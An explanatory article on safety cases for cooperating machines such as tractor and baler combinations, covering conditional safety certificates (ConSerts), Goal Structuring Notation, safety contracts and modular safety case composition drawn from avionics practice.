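# Safety Arguments for Cooperating Systems That Rely on Each Other's Guarantees

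## Why does an ordinary safety case not cover systems that join up in the field?

A farmer can couple a round baler to another manufacturer's tractor and let the baler control the tractor by sending commands for speed, steering and other functions over a shared communication standard. Engineers call this a system of systems: independently built systems that connect to provide a function none of them provides alone. Vehicles driving in a platoon and factory robots that rely on another company's sensors are other examples. Each manufacturer can show that its own product is safe, but often only if it assumes that the partner system behaves in a certain way. A safety argument for these systems therefore has to be conditional. The baler's manufacturer gives a guarantee, which is a safety property that others may rely on, and specifies demands, which are the safety properties the tractor must provide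 for the guarantee to hold.

The industry calls this function Tractor Implement Management (TIM), and Massey Ferguson already offers it on its 9S tractors. In the company's field trials with a large square baler, TIM cut the variation in flakes per bale (flakes are the slices that make up a square bale) from about 13 to three or four. Both machines in those trials were the same brand. *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, from the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), describes the procedure for connecting tractors and implements of different brands. Each product must pass a conformance test to receive a digital certificate. When a tractor and an implement first connect, they check the certificates and exchange a key, which they check again at every start. Only then can the implement control the tractor without the driver. The procedure establishes that both products conform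 to the communication standard, and each must also meet the safety standards that apply to it, but neither requirement is a safety analysis of the particular pair.

### From hazard to safety case

Ordinary safety engineering starts from the harm a product could do. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) takes its basic terms from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Car engineers describe it as something observable in the whole vehicle, such as unintended acceleration, rather than as a fault in one chip. A hazard usually causes harm only in certain situations. A tractor that lurches forward in an empty field may hurt nobody, but it may kill a worker who is clearing straw from the baler.

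Engineers estimate the risk of each such event and set a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement. Here the goal might be that the tractor never moves off while the baler's doors are open. Every safety requirement also has an integrity level, a grade for how rigorously engineers must implement and verify it. Car engineers use the ASIL scale, and makers of farm machinery use AgPL. Engineers then look for causes using fault trees, which work backwards from a dangerous failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each part can fail. They use the results to derive requirements for individual parts, and they test whether the finished parts meet them.

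A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The wider term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security. A safety case falls short of proof because, as Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, engineers would have to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, and they have finite resources for a possibly infinite search. The stated environment, which for the tractor includes the baler, limits that search.

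### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. Its reference definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Suppose the tractor's manufacturer uses GSN to argue about TIM's safety.

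The top goal, a rectangle, holds the main claim: "The tractor is acceptably safe while an implement controls its speed." A context element beside it refers to the hazard list on which the claim rests. The strategy, a parallelogram below the goal, is to argue through the listed hazards one at a time. Below that are two further goals. The first is that the tractor never exceeds the driver's speed limit, whatever the implement requests. Two solutions, circles beneath this goal, refer to the evidence for it, a fault tree and a test report. The second goal is that the tractor never moves off while someone is reaching into the implement. Lines with solid arrowheads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context.

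The goal about the worker is the difficult one, because the tractor has no sensor on the baler's doors and so its manufacturer has no evidence. The author can leave the goal undeveloped, which GSN marks with a hollow diamond, or attach the assumption "The implement requests movement only when its doors are closed," which GSN draws as an oval with the letter A. SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated, and the assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached.

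The diagram is now complete in form, but it is only as sound as that assumption. A GSN diagram presents the lower claims as sufficient for the upper one, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true. Rushby points out that a claim depends on every one of its supporting claims being true, so it relies on an assumption as much as on a claim backed by a test report. Before the 2021 version of GSN appeared, Rushby also complained that the notation left the meaning of assumptions and context vague, and that no tool checked an assumption at the place where somebody else relied on the claim. A colleague can make that check within one company, but it is unclear who would make it when two companies' products meet in a field.

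### The premises that fail

Certification normally assumes that the assessor can see the finished system. Trapp writes that IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, requires engineers to determine and evaluate all interactions between hardware and software. It also requires them to consider, in every safety activity, all operating modes of the system and of the systems that work with it. But a tractor manufacturer cannot list the operating modes of a baler that a competitor will design five years from now.

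Certification also depends on an integrator, a party that assembles the system and is responsible for its safety. Rushby (2007) notes in *Just-in-Time Certification* that the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and has no procedure for certifying an operating system apart from the airplane that uses it. The usual defence is that safety is a property of the whole system, and Rushby gives an example that supports this. A jet engine must deliver no more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, because the thrust could blow them off. The reverser's controller must therefore signal the engine's controller. The need for this signal arises from the physical effect of the thrust on the doors, so engineers have to examine both machines together to discover it and would not find it by studying the two controllers' software. Trapp also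 reports that many problems arise only when engineers combine units that were sound on their own.

European law recognises that farmers join machines together in the field. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, has a category called interchangeable equipment, which covers devices that the operator attaches to a machine or tractor already in service in order to change its function. The baler fits this definition, while the tractor falls under a separate regulation. Where machines are designed to work together, the machinery regulation also requires that the stop controls of one can halt the related equipment if its continued running may be dangerous. The baler's manufacturer can build in the stop command, but only the tractor's manufacturer can make sure that the tractor obeys. AEF does not take responsibility for this either. Its declaration makes the manufacturers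 alone responsible for the safety of their products and limits its own role to providing a framework. According to Interempresas' *Maquinaria agrícola*, a Spanish trade-press article, every farm machine placed on the EU market from 20 January 2027 must have documentation under the new regulation.

The remaining premise, that a modified system is a new system and must be certified again, is stricter than the law. Trapp argues that a system that adapts itself in operation would have to meet the same rules as one that engineers modify in the workshop, with an impact analysis and renewed validation of the changed parts or even of the whole. On that reading, every new coupling would restart the process. But the European Union regulation defines a "substantial modification" as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls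 for particular kinds of new protective measure. Hitching up a baler of a kind the tractor's manufacturer planned for would hardly qualify. The engineering difficulty remains, because somebody still has to work out whether a given partner brings a new hazard.

### Why pairwise approval does not scale

Manufacturers cannot practically assess every combination of products, although the industry has assessed particular pairs of tractor and implement. With 20 tractor models, 30 implements and 5 sensors, there are 20 × 30 × 5 = 3,000 triples. If an assessor needed one working day for each, which is optimistic, the job would take over 13 years. If each product also had three software versions in use, there would be 27 versions of each triple, or 81,000 in total. Each new tractor model would add 150 triples, even without counting software versions.

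Many of those triples will never meet in a field, and some will be similar enough to share an analysis. Even so, the number of combinations grows as a product, while the number of machines grows only as a sum. A method that assesses each model once, and leaves only a mechanical comparison for when the machines are coupled, would need 55 assessments in the example, plus one for each new model.

Compatibility of functions already works roughly like this. AEF runs a database where a user can select a tractor, a terminal and an implement and see which functions the combination supports. The database does not show whether those functions are safe in that combination.

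### Which systems a conditional guarantee can reach

A closed system has a final integrator who guarantees its safety, and its structure stays within the range that the integrator assessed. The tractor and the baler are each closed systems on their own.

A tractor and baler coupled together form an open system of systems within a closed ecosystem. Agriculture is closed in this sense because all products follow common rules and engineers know the possible kinds of collaboration, at least in the abstract. Nobody can predict which baler a given tractor will be coupled to, but because it is known that a baler may send a tractor a request to change speed, the industry can analyse that kind of request once and agree on safety rules for it. In an open ecosystem, products from different industries are connected without common rules, and nobody has considered beforehand what they might do together.

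The time available for a safety check also depends on how the systems join. A tractor and a baler can join while standing still, so there is time for an analysis, and the farmer, though not a safety expert, can carry out and confirm simple manual checks. Cars that settle the right of way among themselves at a crossroads have to join while moving, so the check must finish within a hard time limit and without human help.

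Conditional guarantees suit open systems inside a closed ecosystem. A guarantee can meet a demand only if both manufacturers mean the same thing by terms such as "safe stop", and the ecosystem's common rules define those terms. Coupling systems at a standstill is easier than joining them in motion, which is possible in principle but requires a much stricter checking mechanism. The method does not yet cover open ecosystems, because a manufacturer cannot write a demand about an interaction that nobody has foreseen.

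### Finishing the argument when the machines meet

The proposal is to split the work between design time and operation. At design time, each manufacturer's engineers build the safety argument for their own product as far as they can, and an assessor reviews it. Where the argument depends on a partner, the engineers leave a named condition open rather than hide the dependence in an assumption. When two products meet, they check whether each one's guarantees satisfy the other's demands, and allow the joint function only if both do. Trapp, whose conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) put such conditions into machine-readable form, wants to move only as much responsibility from people to machines as necessary, partly because certification bodies are more likely to accept the result. A combination that forms in operation must also, by Trapp's standard, be as safe as one that engineers integrated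 during development. Trapp notes, but sets aside, the social drawback that people trust products partly because a human expert made the final check, and here no expert does.

Rushby had argued some years earlier for moving part of certification to this moment. The 2007 paper, which Rushby calls "a call and a manifesto", starts with software that configures itself at installation. Such software has too many possible configurations to test, but a check at load time has to consider only the one about to run. Rushby would move only automated calculations out of design time and leave human judgement there. For components that meet in operation, Rushby proposes that each one publish a model of its behaviour and of its requirements for safe operation. A component with a fault would publish a weaker model, but it might instead publish a false one. Rushby therefore suggests trusting only components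 whose certification shows enough redundancy to report accurately even as they degrade, or comparing the models of several redundant components. Engineers would still have to show at design time that each published model matches the component's real behaviour, that the models agree with one another, and that their combined behaviour satisfies the safety claims.

A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gave the open conditions a logical form:

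*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

Given the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, one can prove that the design *S* satisfies the requirement *R*. Listing the assumptions separately lets engineers look for evidence for each, ask what would follow if it were false, and in some cases use a monitor to check it during operation. One such assumption would be that the baler's doors are closed.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor, and Rushby gives an example. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild excursions because a sensor unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while its restart procedure allowed for at most one. A monitor could not simply have checked that assumption, because detecting which component is faulty is itself the hard part. Rushby therefore presents runtime checks as an addition to assurance before deployment, not a replacement for it.

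Both papers are proposals, and the work they helped to start is unfinished. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists runtime certification and safety cases that change during operation among several related lines of research, and finds that the runtime approaches are generally only weakly linked to design-time verification results. For systems with learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats getting from evidence about components to a defensible claim about the whole system as the central scientific problem of composition.

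## What does a conditional guarantee say?

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a list of guarantees with a condition attached to each. Safety experts or an authorised body issue it during development, after checking the manufacturer's safety argument by hand, as for an ordinary certificate. Schneider developed the framework in a doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014). In this framework, the result of checking the partner systems' certificates against each other serves as a safety certificate for the combined system.

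The inputs to a condition are demands on partners and runtime evidence, which consists of true-or-false checks that the system makes for itself during operation. In *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015) add runtime evidence because safety is not purely modular. Some conditions concern the combination of systems or its surroundings, and no single partner can guarantee those.

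### One Boolean function per guarantee

Each guarantee has its own Boolean function, in which every input and the output are either true or false. Schneider and Trapp represent the function as a tuple, (*D*, *R*, *BG*, *E*, *g*):

- *D* is the set of demands. Each is a variable that is true when a partner's guarantee meets the demand.
- *R* is the set of runtime evidence. Each is a variable that is true when the check succeeds.
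- *BG* is the set of Boolean gates. An AND gate is true only if all its inputs are true, and an OR gate is true if at least one is.
- *E* is the set of directed edges, the arrows that connect inputs to gates, gates to one another, and the last gate to the guarantee.
- *g* is the output, the guarantee itself.

This function is drawn as a directed acyclic graph. The arrows never loop back, so a guarantee cannot be one of its own conditions. A complete ConSert is a set of these functions, one for each guarantee level of each service the system offers.

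Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute where Schneider and Trapp worked on ConSerts, has published an introductory manual, *Opus: The Book of ConSerts* (2022). In its main example, a person passes boxes of material to a robot arm while a laser scanner watches the surrounding floor. One of the guarantees is that the far part of the surroundings is free of people:

*g* = (*z* ∨ *s*) ∧ *a*

Here *z* means the far zone is unoccupied, *s* means a detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m/s, and *a* means a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. The symbol ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. All three inputs are runtime evidence, so *D* is empty.

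Suppose somebody is walking through the far zone at 1.5 m/s and the engineer has approved the installation. Then *z* is false, *s* and *a* are true, and the guarantee holds. If the speed reading is then lost, the manual's software counts the unknown value as false, so *z* and *s* are false and the guarantee is withdrawn, even though the installation is still approved.

Counting unknown values as false is safe because the functions have no NOT gate. With only AND and OR, changing an input from true to false can never make a false guarantee true, so missing information can only remove guarantees. Engineers therefore have to phrase every input as a favorable condition, such as "the zone is unoccupied".

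In the first of those two results, the guarantee held while somebody was there, even though the manual names it "Far Environment Unoccupied by Humans". A slow walker presumably leaves the robot enough time to stop, but the name would mislead an engineer at another company who relied on it. The function computes only whether the condition is true, so the safety argument must establish whether the condition justifies the guarantee.

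### The baler's three guarantees

Schneider and colleagues assume a convention among manufacturers of farm machinery that whoever supplies the TIM application is responsible for the whole automated combination. In their example the application runs on the baler, so the baler's manufacturer has to analyse the hazards of tractor and baler together without knowing which tractor will be used. The tractor might accelerate or steer by itself during work. At a standstill, it might accelerate by itself, or its power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives the implement, might start.

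Under ISO 25119, the safety standard for farm machinery, engineers rate how severe the harm from a hazard would be, how well people can control the situation, and how often they are exposed to it. Self-acceleration at a standstill is life-threatening and nobody can control it, so it gets a 3 for both severity and controllability. Its exposure rating depends on where the machine operates. Near housing, bystanders may be at risk for 1 to 10% of the operating time, which is exposure 3 and requires AgPL d. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1 to 1%, which is exposure 2 and requires only the less strict AgPL c.

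An ordinary certificate would have to assume the worst location and require AgPL d everywhere. A ConSert can instead take the location into account, using a GPS position and an annotated map. The baler's certificate then has three levels of guarantee:

1. A high-integrity guarantee allows all the automated functions.
2. A medium-integrity guarantee allows them only in certain areas, or with restrictions.
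3. A default guarantee allows very limited operation, for example without automated steering or acceleration from a standstill.

Schneider and colleagues point out that the location check must itself be safe, and they assume it can be made safe. This is a large assumption, because if the map omitted a new housing estate, the baler would accept the lower integrity level where the higher one is required.

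Their notation for the best of the three guarantees begins like this:

`TIMBalingSwSc(1): AgPL = b, SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`

The first term is the type of service, here baling with a swath scanner. The scanner is a sensor on the front of the tractor that measures the row of cut crop. The number in brackets is the guarantee's rank, with 1 as the best. "AgPL = b" is shorthand for setting level b for every safety property that the industry's standard lists for this service. The last term shown sets a stricter level, AgPL d, for one property, self-acceleration at a standstill. Further terms follow, including one that sets AgPL d for late acceleration, with 30 seconds as a parameter. The industry's common rules have to define all these names and parameters.

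A much simplified version of the three functions needs only three inputs. Let *p* be the demand that the tractor prevents self-acceleration at a standstill with AgPL d, and *q* the same demand with AgPL c. Let *f* be the runtime evidence that the machines are away from housing. Then:

*g*₁ = *p*

*g*₂ = *q* ∧ *f*

*g*₃ = true

The default guarantee has no conditions, so the baler can always give it. A tractor that guarantees AgPL d meets both demands, because d is stricter than c.

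| Tractor guarantees | Location | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | Baler gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgPL d | near housing | true | false | true | *g*₁ |
| AgPL c | open field | false | true | true | *g*₂ |
| AgPL c | near housing | false | false | true | *g*₃ |

When several guarantees hold, the system selects the one with the best rank. Schneider and colleagues say more sophisticated orderings could be useful, but nobody has developed them yet. A single ranking works for the baler because each level allows less than the one above. A single ranking would be awkward for a machine that could offer either full speed without automated steering or low speed with it, because its engineers would have to decide in advance which is better.

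The baler's manufacturer also has some choice over which demands to make. If a fault in the tractor could cause a hazard, the baler's engineers can demand that the tractor's manufacturer prevent it, or they can design the baler to detect and tolerate it. The extra protection makes the baler more expensive to develop but allows it to work with more tractors.

### What counts as runtime evidence

Any analysis that gives a true or false result during operation can serve as runtime evidence, such as a check of a temperature reading or of the baler's position on a map. Some evidence concerns the combination of systems, such as whether two services are independent of each other, and the systems have to establish this together. Manufacturers are free to design checks that stay within one device, but checks that need information from another company's device require a common standard, or at least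 industry guidelines.

The manual also allows checks made by people, such as the engineer's approval of the robot installation, and assumptions about the environment, such as a workspace built to a particular norm. These look just like sensor readings in the Boolean function, but they aren't continually updated. A scanner updates its result many times a second, while an approval given in March still counts as true in June, even if somebody has moved a table since. The manual's risk assessment lists inadequate installation as a remaining risk because it can make one of the robot's protective measures ineffective.

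### Matching a demand to a guarantee

Each demand must be matched with a guarantee before these functions can be evaluated. This happens at composition time, when the systems check whether their certificates fit together. The manual requires the type of service to be identical, so a latency service cannot meet a demand on a distance service. The guarantee must also cover the same property as the demand, and the property must be of the same kind: binary, a set of categories such as good, medium and bad, or a number. The software tracks the units of numbers so that nobody confuses millimetres with metres. If a demand has no values, such as "installation approved", only the type has to match.

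For numbers and categories, the software then compares the set of values in the guarantee, *G*, with the set in the demand, *D*. Here *D* is the set of values in a single demand, not the set of demands in the tuple. Which set must contain the other depends on the quantity.

Suppose a robot demands that messages arrive within 5 ms, so the demanded range *D* is 0 to 5 ms. A network that guarantees delays of 0 to 3 ms meets this demand because every delay it allows is in *D*. A network that guarantees 0 to 8 ms does not, because it allows delays longer than 5 ms. For an "at most" demand like this one, the guaranteed range *G* must lie inside *D*, written *G* ⊆ *D*.

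Free time works the other way round. The robot needs a guarantee that nobody can reach it before it stops. If stopping takes 0.8 seconds, it demands a free period from 0 to 0.8 seconds. A workspace that guarantees 0 to 1 second covers that period, so the match requires *D* ⊆ *G*. If the engineers reversed this condition, the software would accept a workspace that guarantees only 0.3 seconds, and a person could reach the arm while it was still moving.

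This mistake is easy to make. *ConSerts*, the chapter of Fraunhofer IESE's manual that introduces the machine-readable format, has an example with a demand for a transmission latency of at most 5 ms. The file gives this demand the setting that the manual defines as requiring *D* ⊆ *G*, so the software would accept a network that guarantees 0 to 8 ms and reject one that guarantees 0 to 3 ms. Reviewers therefore have to check the direction of every numerical demand as well as its value.

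The manual also explains where a guaranteed free time comes from. The calculation follows ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, and assumes that a person approaches at 1,600 mm/s. The scanner uses up some of the available distance before it can guarantee anything:

minimum depth = 1,600 mm/s × response time + tolerances + *C*

The allowance *C* accounts for ways of reaching in that the scanner would miss, and equals 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the installation height. A scanner with a 30 ms scan cycle that evaluates every result twice and needs another 35 ms to process the signal has a response time of 95 ms, in which a person covers 152 mm. If the tolerances add up to 100 mm and the scanner is 300 mm above the floor, *C* is 1,080 mm and the minimum depth is 1,332 mm. A protective zone of exactly that depth guarantees no free time. A zone of 3,000 mm leaves 1,668 mm,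 which a person covers in about 1.04 seconds. Network delays take up 40 ms of that, so the workspace can guarantee the robot about one second. A robot that needs 0.8 seconds to stop at reduced speed and 1.5 seconds at full speed could then run only at reduced speed.

With more than two systems, the order of matching matters. The manual's procedure adds systems one at a time, starting with those that have no demands, and rejects a system if any of its demands has no match among the systems already present. The user has to find an order that works. Two systems that each have a demand on the other cannot join this way, because neither can go first. This could easily happen with the tractor and baler, because the tractor depends on the baler's doors being closed and the baler depends on the tractor standing still. The convention that makes the baler's manufacturer responsible for the whole can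 avoid this problem. The baler can check its own doors as runtime evidence, so the tractor has to guarantee only its own behaviour.

### How safety contracts differ

Software engineers were writing conditional guarantees of this kind before ConSerts existed. A safety contract pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees about the component. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) gives a rule for comparing contracts, under which one dominates another if it has weaker assumptions and stronger guarantees. A tractor manufacturer could use this rule to check a software update. If the new version requires no more of its partners and guarantees no less, every baler that worked with the old contract also works with the new one.

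A simple pair of assumptions and guarantees is awkward for a component that many customers will use in different ways. If the supplier includes every assumption that any of the guarantees needs, hardly any customer can meet them all. Sljivo, Carlson and colleagues, in *Fostering Reuse within Safety-critical Component-based Systems through Fine-grained Contracts*, therefore combine strong and weak contracts:

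*A* → (*G* ∧ (*B*₁ → *H*₁) ∧ … ∧ (*B*ₙ → *H*ₙ))

The arrow means "if … then". The strong assumption *A* must hold whenever the component is used, so the strong guarantee *G* always applies. The component can be used whether or not each weak assumption *B* holds, but the customer gets the matching weak guarantee *H* only if it does.

One example is a component that sends messages and relies on another to encrypt them. The strong contract is that sending always finishes if encryption always finishes. One weak contract adds that sending takes at most 30 ms if encryption takes at most 10 ms and the customer uses a particular compiler and processor type. Another adds that, with the same compiler and processor, the component needs at most 5 KiB of memory. The assumptions therefore cover the hardware and the compiler as well as the partner component.

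A weak guarantee can still be essential to a particular customer. *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse* (Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues) applies the method to an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within 10 ms. The strong assumption is that the two brake pedal signals agree. The timing guarantees are in weak contracts because they depend on the platform and compiler. For one combination, the control unit takes at most 5 ms and the hydraulics at most another 5 ms. With a different compiler, the brakes can still be used under the strong contract, but the aircraft's integrator needs another basis for claiming that they respond within 10 ms.

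A ConSert's functions resemble a set of weak contracts, since each one adds a guarantee when its conditions hold. But every weak guarantee whose assumptions hold applies at the same time, while a ConSert selects the best-ranked level for a service. The larger difference is that Sljivo and colleagues leave some checks to human judgement, by allowing plain-text contracts for matters too complex to formalise. A ConSert has to reduce every remaining condition to true or false, because no engineer is present when the baler is connected to the tractor.

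That reduction loses information. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) proposes contracts for factory equipment with three parts: a condition, a property and a confidence, so that an integrator can judge whether a positioning system or a pressure sensor is dependable enough for a particular factory. A ConSert includes the integrity level, but that measures how rigorously engineers developed a safety function, not how often a radio signal gives the right position in a hall full of metal. To use a confidence figure in a Boolean function, somebody has to set a threshold beforehand.

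### The record behind the certificate

Neither a ConSert nor a safety contract contains the reasons for believing it. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) states that a contract specifies what experts must support with argument and evidence, but that designing with contracts does not show what that argument should contain.

Schneider and colleagues propose a wider record, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), to hold this material. A DDI contains a system's dependability requirements, the arguments that it meets them, and the safety analyses that serve as evidence. It also describes how faults spread through the system. Engineers produce it during design, issue it when they release the product, and maintain it for the rest of the product's life. It needs a common format because companies use different tools, and it must let suppliers omit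 details that would reveal trade secrets.

*DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the part that other companies see uses a standard format for assurance cases, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. Fault trees or statistical models may lie behind that part. A supplier can export the argument for its component in this format, and the company that builds the complete system can include it in its own safety case. One planned use is in European train control, where different companies often supply the equipment on the train and the equipment beside the track.

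Schneider and colleagues call ConSerts an "embryonic" form of DDI, limited to safety and to the moment when systems connect. Armengaud and colleagues place them at the lowest of several levels. With ConSerts, engineers finish the assurance case at design time and leave open only the questions they already know about. At a higher level, a system would run its own tests to gather missing evidence. At the highest level, it would redo the hazard analysis and set its own safety goals, which Armengaud and colleagues considered hardly conceivable in 2017.

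Progress in joining the two ideas has been slow. Fraunhofer IESE's 2022 manual still describes integrating ConSerts into DDIs as ongoing work in SESAME, a European research project on teams of robots. According to CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, SESAME later developed executable DDIs that accompany such robots throughout their lifecycle. Aslansefat and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of this kind, SafeDrones, which assesses a drone's reliability and risk during flight. Such an estimate could serve as runtime evidence in a ConSert once engineers had decided the highest level of risk at which the evidence still counts as "true".

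## How are the safety cases of different suppliers joined?

When a baler accepts a tractor's guarantee, it compares two short certificates. Each certificate is backed by a full safety case, which one company wrote without seeing the other's. Somebody has to show that a claim in the tractor's safety case supports the claim that the baler's safety case leaves unsupported. Aircraft engineers worked on this problem more than a decade before Schneider's thesis on ConSerts. They divided the safety case into modules and recorded how a claim in one module supports a claim in another. This record is called a safety case contract. It connects two arguments, whereas a safety contract states what a single component assumes and guarantees.

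### What a module must reveal

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) starts from Integrated Modular Avionics, in which many aircraft functions run on shared computers and engineers can change which function runs where. Assessing every possible configuration would cost too much for all but very small systems, but a safety case for only one configuration would give up the flexibility that made shared computers attractive. Kelly proposes building the safety case from modules that follow the structure of the system, so that engineers can replace one module and keep the rest.

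Each module covers one aspect of the system and has its own claims, argument, evidence and context. It also has an interface, which is the part that authors of other modules can see. Kelly's interface has seven items. For a baler, they might look like this:

| Interface item | Example from the baler's module |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims the module supports | Automated baling is acceptably safe |
| 2. Evidence in the module | Fault tree for the baler's controller |
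| 3. Context in the module | Hazard list; fields with slopes of up to 15% |
| 4. Claims that still need support from elsewhere | The tractor does not accelerate by itself at a standstill |
| 5. Claims that a named module supports | The door sensor detects an open door (sensor supplier's module) |
| 6. Evidence in a named module | The sensor supplier's test report |
| 7. Context in a named module | The temperature range for which the supplier designed the sensor |

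A module's author can keep intermediate claims private. Claims that other modules may use are public goals, and each has a small module symbol in the corner of its rectangle. To use a public goal from another module, an author draws an away goal, which is a rectangle that repeats the claim and names the module that contains its argument.

Kelly requires authors to reveal all evidence and context, however deep in the argument they occur, and uses the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, recounts that the rocket crashed forty seconds after take-off in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The software had worked on the older rocket, and nobody re-examined the assumptions behind it.

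The interface resembles rely-guarantee reasoning, a method for specifying software operations that can interfere with one another. A rely condition states what an operation may assume about that interference, and a guarantee condition states the operation's effect if the rely conditions are true. In Kelly's adaptation, item 1 is the guarantee and items 4 to 7 are the rely conditions. The other module must also contain nothing that contradicts items 2 and 3.

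### Two tests for joining modules

Kelly's first test is whether the claims match. Engineers compare the claims that need support in each module with the claims that the other supports. If a match is only partial, several modules together may support one claim. Engineers join modules two at a time, and the order makes no difference.

Two modules can also support each other. For example, the baler's module may need a claim about the tractor's brakes while the tractor's module needs a claim about the baler's doors. This is circular only if the two claims depend on each other. Fraunhofer IESE's procedure for matching ConSerts is stricter and excludes all pairs of modules that support each other.

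The second test is whether the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent. Kelly admits that this is easy to state but hard to satisfy. For example, one supplier may have analysed how each part of a component can fail, while another has a fault tree for the whole system, and the two may describe the same failures differently. Or one supplier's calculation may assume that two parts fail independently, while a system diagram in the other supplier's module shows that they share a power supply. A reader who has only one of the modules would not see the conflict.

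After both tests, engineers check that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. They then fill in a contract table, which lists the modules, the matched claims, the context and evidence judged consistent, and the resolved cross-references. If a supplier later rewrites its module, the other modules can stay the same as long as the contract still holds. Kelly does not expect these matches alone to make a complete safety case, because effects that arise from the combination need their own modules.

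Modules can also be used to translate between standards. Kelly gives the example of software developed to a civil aviation standard but used in a military system, where the safety case needs a claim under a defence standard with different integrity levels. The module breaks each claim into its detailed requirements, such as those for testing and coding, and contains an argument from one set to the other. A farm machinery maker that bought a sensor developed under a car standard would need a similar module to translate the sensor's ASIL into an AgPL.

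### What the avionics companies found

In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence funded the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems, General Dynamics UK and Westland Helicopters, to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, reports that the contract tables caused three kinds of trouble.

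The engineers were unsure what the table should cover and struggled to fit the necessary information into it. The table had columns for the claim that needed support and the claim that provided it, but no place for the reasoning between them. That reasoning can be as complex as any step inside a module and can have its own assumptions. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see which modules a contract linked.

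The group also had to decide how many goals to make public. Keeping the number small makes it easier for engineers to work out whom a change affects, but publishing more goals lets other projects reuse more of the module. Fenn and colleagues recommend keeping the number small and letting only a module's owner change a goal's status. An integrator who needs a private goal has to ask the owner to publish it, which is practical inside a consortium but would be slow between competitors.

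To replace the table, the group wrote each contract as a GSN module. The top element is an away goal that repeats the claim needing support. One or more away goals below it repeat the supporting claims, with a strategy and a justification where the step needs explaining. GSN normally forbids support under an away goal, because the argument for that goal belongs in the module it came from. The group made an exception for contract modules but required the original module to leave the claim undeveloped. The 2021 GSN standard from SCSC includes contract modules with the same exception, but still allows a table.

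### A match that fails below the title

The group's main example is several applications sharing one aircraft computer. The applications' safety case depends on the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The architecture's safety case includes a public goal called "Partitioning". A partition is a separate share of the computer's resources, and giving each application its own is a standard way to stop applications from interfering with each other. From its title, this goal appears to provide the claim that the applications' safety case depends on.

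But a context note below the public goal in the architecture's argument limits that argument to partitions p and q. Suppose the aircraft has three applications, in partitions p, q and r. The architecture's evidence doesn't cover r, so it can't rule out that the application there sends data to the other two. The match fails even though the titles agree and each supplier's argument is sound within its own limits.

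An engineer who looked only at the notes attached directly to the two claims would miss this. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to collect context from elsewhere in both arguments. The claim needing support inherits all context from the claims above it, because that context determines what the claim covers. The supporting claim also inherits context from above, and the contract must include any note below it that narrows what the argument proves. The contract's author then compares the two sets of context and has to justify that the supporting claim covers what the other claim needs. In the example, the engineers could keep all applications in p and q, obtain evidence for r, or find another module with a claim about r.

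The two sets of context do not have to be the same. The architecture's context may refer to modes of the operating system that the applications' engineers have never heard of. Fenn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect independent suppliers to write matching context. They require the supporting claim to satisfy the other claim within that other claim's context, and both sets of context to be capable of being true at the same time. They had no general method for showing this and left it for further work.

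SCSC has since made the limits easier to find by requiring a module's default interface to list, for each public goal, all the context that applies to it, including notes attached elsewhere. Under the standard, an author who links a claim to an away goal also asserts that their contexts are consistent, and is responsible for checking that they are.

ConSerts are particularly prone to missing context, because the machines compare only what is in the certificates. Suppose a tractor's manufacturer tested its protection against self-acceleration only on slopes of up to 10%, and recorded this in a context note in the safety case. A baler working on a 15% slope would still accept the guarantee, since the type and integrity level match. To prevent this, the tractor's engineers have to include every note that narrows a guarantee in the certificate, for example by making a slope reading one of the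 guarantee's conditions.

### Naming the supporter or leaving it open

An author whose claim needs support from another module can identify the source of that support more or less specifically. An away goal names one claim in one module. This is the easiest link to follow, but if the supporting module changes, the author may have to edit the dependent one too. In the working group's project, engineers could also name only the module and specify the claim in the contract, but they found that this still forced them to decide early which module would provide the support.

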